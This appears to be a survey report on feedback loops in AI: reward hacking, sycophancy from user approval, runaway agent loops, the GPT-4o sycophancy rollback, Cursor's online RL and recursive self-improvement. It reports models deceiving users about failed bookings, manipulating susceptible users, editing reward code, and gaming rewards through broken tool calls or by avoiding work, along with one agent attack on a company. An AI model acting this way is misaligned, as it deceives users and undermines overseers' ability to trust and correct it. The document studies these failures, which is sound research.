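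$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Nothing is known about any other answers, so a loop can at most find the best of the relevant ones. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so if $2pM$ rises from a thousand to a million, the ceiling goes from $3.7\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ adds risk with no prospect of a larger gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

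The theorem assumes that someone picked the pairs without knowing which answers were good. A pipeline that keeps collecting comparisons of its latest answers does not fit that assumption and may get more from each comparison. But limiting how far each release of such a pipeline may move from the previous one does not limit the total change over ten releases.

### Training on simulated approval

A user's thumbs-up is an attractive score because it is free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on the approval of simulated users. In each round, Llama talked to the users, a language model decided what feedback they would give, and Llama was trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

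In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds the model was telling them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement. When the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their self-descriptions and treated everyone else properly. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations from such a system has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

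The remedies did less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety benchmarks. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but then learned to talk users out of booking. Choosing the best past version, which worked for Pythia, would not help here. The researchers already tested the version with the highest approval, as a developer normally would, and it had learned to exploit its users.

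The researchers simulated all the users in this study and designed the situations to reward bad behaviour. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 (covered in the next section), which suggests that the problem also occurs with real users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used less contrived tasks. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated readers chose between pairs. Each model then trained once on the winning texts and on the readers' comments. These are the percentages of texts with each fault, as judged by GPT-4o:

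| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou's abstract reports the largest change as 188.6% more disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. It doesn't mention that Llama's rate on the same task fell. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms, but they came from a single round of training. The training did increase appeal, at least for sales, where human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether repeated training keeps raising the rates.

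### Reward hacking learned during reinforcement learning

Models can also learn a general tendency to satisfy whatever gives the score. Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning with correct tests, then gave them the problems with two wrong tests. Training raised the number of hacking errors from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. The trained models write more correct programs, so there are more that they could spoil to satisfy wrong tests, but their accuracy on ordinary problems rose by at most 55%, while the errors more than tripled. The models probably learned to satisfy the tests because the tests had always been right in training.

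*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a similar comparison, made on a benchmark for agents with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one model family. It also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, since fooling a reward model, special-casing a visible test and tampering with the test program are different behaviours.

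Some evidence suggests that hacking learned on one task spreads to others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour carried over to situations of the same type and often to different types. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks that it could pass only by cheating, from flattery to false checklists, and then tested it on a task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in two of three repetitions, though very rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts without reflection, but this comparison is weak because the researchers stopped two of the three single-attempt repetitions early for lack of successful examples.

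### Loops that keep improving

Other loops improve steadily under a score. The training that made Chen and colleagues' models too trusting also raised their success on a separate set of programming problems, from 22.7% to 31.7% for one model and from 32.3% to 38.5% for the other. Both models had trained with at most three attempts per problem but kept improving up to the eighth. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that repeated revision consistently helped on competition mathematics. On open-ended tasks scored by a language model, a larger model gained reliably, while smaller ones stayed level or got worse.

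Mathematics and programming have two advantages over essay writing in these loops. A failed test shows what is wrong, so a revision can fix that error without disturbing the rest. In essays, errors are easiest to identify in grammar, which was also the one part of the rubric where people kept seeing progress. The score also has a natural end point in programming, because a correct program passes every correct test and needs no further changes, whereas an essay judge can always ask for more vivid detail.

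A checkable score can also limit the effect of a less reliable one. In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025), a model learned to imitate tidier versions of its own reasoning while a separate score rewarded correct answers. A language-model judge rated the trained model's reasoning lower than the rewritten texts, but the model's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The paper suggests the correctness score kept the model from overfitting to the rewritten style.

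These advantages depend on the checks being right. One model's accuracy on the problems with swapped tests initially fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight attempts. After Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training data, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points over eight attempts, as it had learned to keep a correct program despite a wrong test. But it did slightly worse on the separate set of problems, where every test was right and it should have followed the feedback.

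## Records of feedback failures in deployed systems

Most of the loops in the last few sections ran in experiments that researchers built to study them. Evidence about deployed agents comes from their code, companies' accounts of their own mistakes, and official investigations. The code is the easiest to survey because thousands of agent projects publish it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched this code for loops that aren't guaranteed to stop.

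### Unbounded loops in published code

They call such a defect an infinite agentic loop. It is a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit on the number of repetitions. Nearly every agent contains a loop, so the difficulty is to tell which loops lack a limit. Their scanner reads a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits. Agent frameworks, the libraries that developers build agents with, can create a loop that is not written as one in the source code.
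2. It connects these elements into a graph and finds every group of steps that can lead back to itself.
3. It keeps the loops that a running agent can reach and that contain a costly call or make the stored text grow.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. A cap of ten turns on one agent does not count if an outer loop can restart that agent forever. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count either.

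In a project called Bisheng, the program keeps querying the model as long as the model's last reply included a tool call. Each web search adds messages to the history, which the program sends back to the model. An apparent exit command in the code ends only an inner loop. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the program handles an empty reply by adding the line "Respond with a real output" and querying the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

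Hou and colleagues ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub and found 340 candidates in 264 of them. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded those that seemed harmless, which left 74 reports. Checking these by hand, the researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had a limit where the scanner could not detect it, such as in a default setting of three iterations. Retries after an error accounted for 17 of the failures, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14.

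The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but the true share with such a defect is probably higher. When the researchers repeated the language-model step twice on the same candidates, it kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed failures the first time and 60 the second, so it may have discarded other real failures in the original run. The paper does not describe manually checking the 266 candidates that the model rejected. Two other methods based on language models found seven failures that the scanner had missed, and the researchers tried those methods only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate.

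The 0.7% figure is not a failure rate in use, because nobody ran the agents. A missing limit does harm only when the loop fails to end by itself. Suppose a program asks the model again whenever a reply is malformed, which happens 2% of the time. If the replies are independent, five malformed replies in a row occur about once in 300 million requests, and the missing limit hardly matters. But if some input makes every reply malformed, the first request with that input never ends. The failure rate therefore depends mostly on how often such inputs arrive, which can't be determined from the code. Nor can the number of people who use each project, and a project needed only one GitHub star to be included in the study.

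### The accounting agent and its $50,000 bill

One deployed agent seems to have met an input of this kind. The case is from the latest edition of *AI Risk and Resilience*, a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a loop without any attacker being involved and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. It generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

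Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he also attributes to the Mandiant report. In his account, a financial-services company used the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent reached a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for an empty field), and the formatting tool it called for that record failed. It kept trying to correct the value instead of passing the record to a person. These details have weaker support than the number of calls and the cost, because Churchill writes on the blog of a company that runs its own agents, and the Help Net Security article mentions neither the corrupted value nor the type of company.

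If his account is right, the retries failed because each attempt ran into the same damaged record, so the loop returned no information that could help the next attempt. Retrying works well for random errors but is useless for permanent ones, and an agent that sees only "formatting failed" may be unable to tell which kind it has hit.

The published figures are totals, so they don't show whether this was a runaway or a failure to stop. They average more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 per call. A model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to reply, so some calls probably ran in parallel. If each failed attempt started several new ones, the loop gain was above 1 and the calls multiplied until something limited them. But a fixed number of processes repeating the same call at a steady rate would produce the same totals.

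In either case the agent was spending over $800 a minute. If an engineer had taken ten minutes to read an alert and find the right process, the agent would have spent more than $8,000 in that time. Churchill also points out that the agent could write directly to billing databases. If it had only been allowed to propose changes, it could still have run up the bill, but it could not have altered live records directly.

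### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Some failures change a model's behaviour without raising costs or call counts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

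The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

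A moderate change in reward weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.) If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The lead changes when ratings exceed one third of the total.

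OpenAI's update generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

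The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Because training had just rewarded the model for good ratings, good ratings in the test showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings still reflected what was good for users. Of the checks that OpenAI describes, only the testers' impressions, which depended least on user approval, gave a warning.

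The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was fast because OpenAI still had the old model and because the model's behavior had changed abruptly enough for people to notice within days.

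OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the new reward. It also says that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier announcement that blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation is consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which training on simulated approval produced harmful flattery, but it does not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. OpenAI withdrew the update before it could train a successor on the flattered users' ratings, so the episode covers only one pass through the feedback loop and does not show whether another would have made the flattery worse.

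### Cursor's models, retrained several times a day

Cursor sends its models round a similar loop many times a week. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how it trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

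$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before if the number of opportunities was the same. The gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejections fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

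Cursor updates Tab so often partly because its training method needs data from the current model. After each update, the existing data describe how users reacted to the previous version, so further training on them corrects a model that is no longer in use. Delay causes the same problem in the control loops described earlier. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

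Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live user interactions, collecting billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Apart from the change in response time, these improvements are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Even so, live training improved a product in daily use, which is surprising given the incidents in this section.

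Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded every example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward kept favouring them over editing, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

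In both cases the model found an action that scored zero when a real attempt would have scored below zero on average. Cursor deliberately included the same option in Tab's reward, because it wants Tab to make no suggestion when one is likely to be wrong. For Composer, nobody had decided how low the chance of success should be before the agent stopped trying.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users who need working code will complain. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and that every attempt to game it becomes a bug report. This argument works better for code than for conversation. A programmer soon finds out that an edit is missing or broken, whereas GPT-4o's users often liked the answers that were bad for them. A hack becomes a bug report only if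 someone notices it, and Composer's two hacks affected things that are easy to count, the number of broken calls and the number of edits.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented failure between automated agents happened on 6 May 2010, before any of today's language models existed. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event from trading records in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

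At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

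This reselling raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster when volume rose. Its designers used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but the program's own sales were now causing part of that volume. As a simplification, suppose each contract it sold led to $m$ contracts of trading within a minute. The program would then sell another $0.09m$ contracts in the next minute, so this path alone would have a loop gain above 1 only if $m$ was more than about 11. The fall in price created a second feedback path by making other programs sell or withdraw from the market.

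At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the selling program kept running for several more minutes. The pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return and interrupting the exchange of contracts among the fast traders. Its effect is a convincing inference from the timing, but nobody can confirm it by rerunning the afternoon without the pause.

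The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Some traded for as little as a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were ones that nobody had expected to be used. The causes stayed in dispute, even with second-by-second records. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader whom the 2010 report had not named, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and they alleged that these had contributed to the crash.

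Groups of language-model agents can also cause serious incidents. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) documents an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Rates, causes and successes missing from incident reports

Churchill claims that almost every expensive agent failure follows the pattern of the accounting case, in which an agent works normally but nobody has told it where to stop. He gives no count, and published incidents cannot establish a failure rate without the total number of runs. A hundred reported runaways would mean one in 10,000 if agents had completed a million runs, but one in ten million if they had completed a billion. Published incidents are also not a random sample. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), for example, draws on assessments and workshops for clients, so it describes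 organisations that had hired a security consultancy.

A company can estimate the rate of feedback failures in its own agents. For example, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and an operator can divide the number of these errors by the number of runs. Some of the runs that hit the limit will be long tasks that were going well, so someone has to read a sample to estimate how many were failures. Even if an operator finds no failures in 10,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean 300 failures a month for a service with a million monthly runs.

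Reports of runaway bills also give little evidence of how much a particular precaution helps. An agent with a working spending cap cannot run up a $50,000 bill unless the cap is that high, so nearly every agent in such reports will have lacked one. Many agents that never caused trouble may have lacked one too. Measuring the benefit of a cap would require comparing similar agents with and without one, including those that had no incident. In the accounting case, an investigator with complete logs could at least replay the run with one change at a time, such as repairing the tool, adding a cap or removing write permission, to see which would have ended it.

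Successful loops rarely leave a public record. The kind of retry that cost one company $50,000 probably fixes many temporary errors every day, but nobody reports a request that worked on the second attempt. Cursor's accounts are an exception because they describe gains as well as problems. However, the company publishes them partly to promote its products, and they can include only the forms of cheating that its staff have found.

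## Measurements of AI systems used to improve AI systems

Cursor's coding models improve by a few percent at a time, and people still design the training. Feedback could be stronger if an agent improved its own code or the research that produces its successor, because each improvement may then make the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea now discussed as recursive self-improvement. Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

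### When improvements add up and when they run away

Suppose an improvement of one unit enables $g$ further units, which enable $g^2$ more, and so on. Everything after the first unit is $g$ times the whole total $S$, so $S = 1 + gS$, and

$$S = 1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g} \quad \text{if } g < 1.$$

| g | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
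| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | no limit |

Here $g$ is the loop gain. When $g$ is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the final total. Raising $g$ from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the total from 10 to 20. Yet after three rounds, a loop that will level off at 10 looks much like one that will never level off.

Improvements can grow slowly even when the gain is above 1, because each round may take a long time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models both the gain and the delay before an improvement increases research productivity. With $g = 1.1$, the size of each round's improvement doubles about every seven rounds. That takes about seven weeks if a round lasts a week, but more than three and a half years if each round requires six months of training.

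The gain will probably also fall over time, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If $g$ starts at 1.2 and falls by a fifth each round, the total improvement levels off at 5.2 times the initial improvement. Bottlenecks have a similar effect. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose training requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the computing power. Making the improvable process ten times as efficient cuts total computing power to 55% of its original level, and further progress on that process can't cut it below 50%. A 1% saving in that process originally reduced the total by 0.5%, but now reduces it by only 0.09%. If nothing else changed, a gain of 1.2 would have dropped to about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

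### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language-model agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations:

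1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

The agent could change its tools and workflow, while the language model's weights, the tests and the rules for picking agents from the archive stayed fixed. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ordinary engineering, such as editing individual lines instead of replacing whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

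In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. Although this result does not give a value for $g$, it is the study's best evidence for feedback, because it suggests that agents that had become better at coding had also become better at improving agents.

Some of the measured gain came from selecting the highest-scoring agent, as with the prompts in the section on scores. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The improvement also transferred to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the rewritten agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original's Polyglot score, while the one developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

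Later systems changed more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *递归自我改进* (2026) that a system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model.

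The AIDE² system ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. But Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the final version is better at making improvements than the first. Some runs of self-improving systems have raised the score without doing the task. Hidden tests reduced this problem in AIDE² but did not eliminate it.

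In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes eight sessions in which the model could test its edits before submitting them. It submitted three and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they could in a feedback loop.

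*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that existing studies do not show that improvement reliably accelerates. Checking the changes may be the main constraint. The November Huxiu article cites an analysis in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. Even if proposing changes were free, the cost per improvement would fall by at most about a quarter.

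### How much of the research AI does

AI companies also use agents in the research behind their next models. Anthropic measures this with an index that grades its research and development work from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, no AI is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It also reports that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5.

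Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating. A model might overrate a similar model's contribution, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rise over time is still informative if the rater and its standards stay the same, but updating the rater could change the figure even if the AI's contribution hasn't changed.

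OpenAI measures success on individual tasks instead. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026), which also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could have a large effect, because the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for running models. In a mix of only these two kinds of job, with both success rates fixed, increasing the share of monitoring jobs from 10% to 40% would raise overall success from 30% to 47%.

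Neither measure shows how much faster AI is improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, using interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. In November 2026 it reported that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

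A speed-up just short of twofold is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that work took no human time and the rest went on as before, research would be only $1/(1-0.26) = 1.35$ times as fast. Supervision and experiments still take time, which would lower that figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the new constraint at Anthropic. But AI also speeds up work that it does not lead, and probably did so from the beginning, because METR dates the acceleration to a time when Claude led less than 1% of the work.

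In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure. METR has criticised Anthropic before, however. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

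Counting code is no more reliable. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. A reader replied to Kwa that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double both the results and the code. On those assumptions, an eightfold rise means researchers now use much more code per result, and nobody knows how much the extra code is worth.

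### Estimating the gain

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from three quantities:

$$g = r \cdot u \cdot s$$

The first, $r$, is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1%. It is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third, $s$, is the gain in a model's capability from more efficient algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its value of 6.5 means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The remaining quantity, $u$, is the percentage increase in research effort per point of capability. It has to be about 15% for $g$ to reach 1.

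Nobody has measured $u$ directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which gives a $g$ of about 0.6. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. A twofold gain would put $g$ at about 0.3.

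Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening. This is consistent with METR's finding of faster progress. In their model, if training compute is constant, a $g$ of 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as growth in staff and experiments alone would. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating.

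Two plausible changes would reverse this conclusion. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the recent return would be 19% per point. The value of $r$ rests on a 2024 estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer one in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would lower $r$ again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

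### Why some expect runaway and others expect it to fade

Some of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a note on the economics paper, METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the first definition.

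People who expect runaway can point out that $g$ seems to be rising and need not rise much further. AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to research, the part of the job that many expected people to keep. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas together with the company's coding agent. Better models also earn more money, which buys more computing power, so the combined feedback can pass the threshold even if the research loop alone does not. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year.

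Gains from AI self-improvement may fade, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Some AI improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. METR tested six models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps; the AI agents started from one of the latest records and could spend up to $10,000, but added little. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-improving system would face the same difficulty after its first successes.

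The strongest objection concerns computing power. Many past algorithmic advances have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms achieve nothing until someone buys more chips. Researchers may also have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips, in which case they, or their agents, could look for different ones if chips became scarce.

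A third possibility is that progress accelerates only on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. AI research might then speed up while the effect on the wider economy lagged.

The recent acceleration may have a cause other than feedback. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's newest model might simply be about five times larger. METR, which had access to confidential data, later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That makes the feedback explanation more likely, but it does not show that the feedback could continue by itself. Compute, staff and spending on agents have all kept growing alongside AI's contribution. Only if that growth stopped would people who think the feedback can sustain itself and people who doubt it expect clearly different results.

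## Methods for measuring a loop and limiting its changes

A single pipeline makes thousands of similar decisions, so its operator can randomise some of them to estimate how much of the pipeline's data merely repeats its earlier choices and how strongly one output affects the next. Feedback in AI research as a whole is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun a year of research with the feedback removed.

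### Telling cause from echo

Suppose a support pipeline chooses between two replies to a common refund question. Over 1,000 cases, it shows reply A 900 times and reply B 100 times. A succeeds 90 times and B 20 times. A has more successes mainly because the pipeline showed it more often. If the pipeline learns from these counts, it will show A even more often, which will give A still more successes.

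Inverse-propensity weighting removes this echo. Whenever the pipeline makes a choice, it logs the probability $p$ with which it made that choice. Each success then counts as $1/p$ successes, so a reply with a one-in-ten chance of appearing gets ten times the credit when it works:

| | Times shown | Successes | Probability | Weighted successes | Rate over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 | 10% |
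| Reply B | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 20% |

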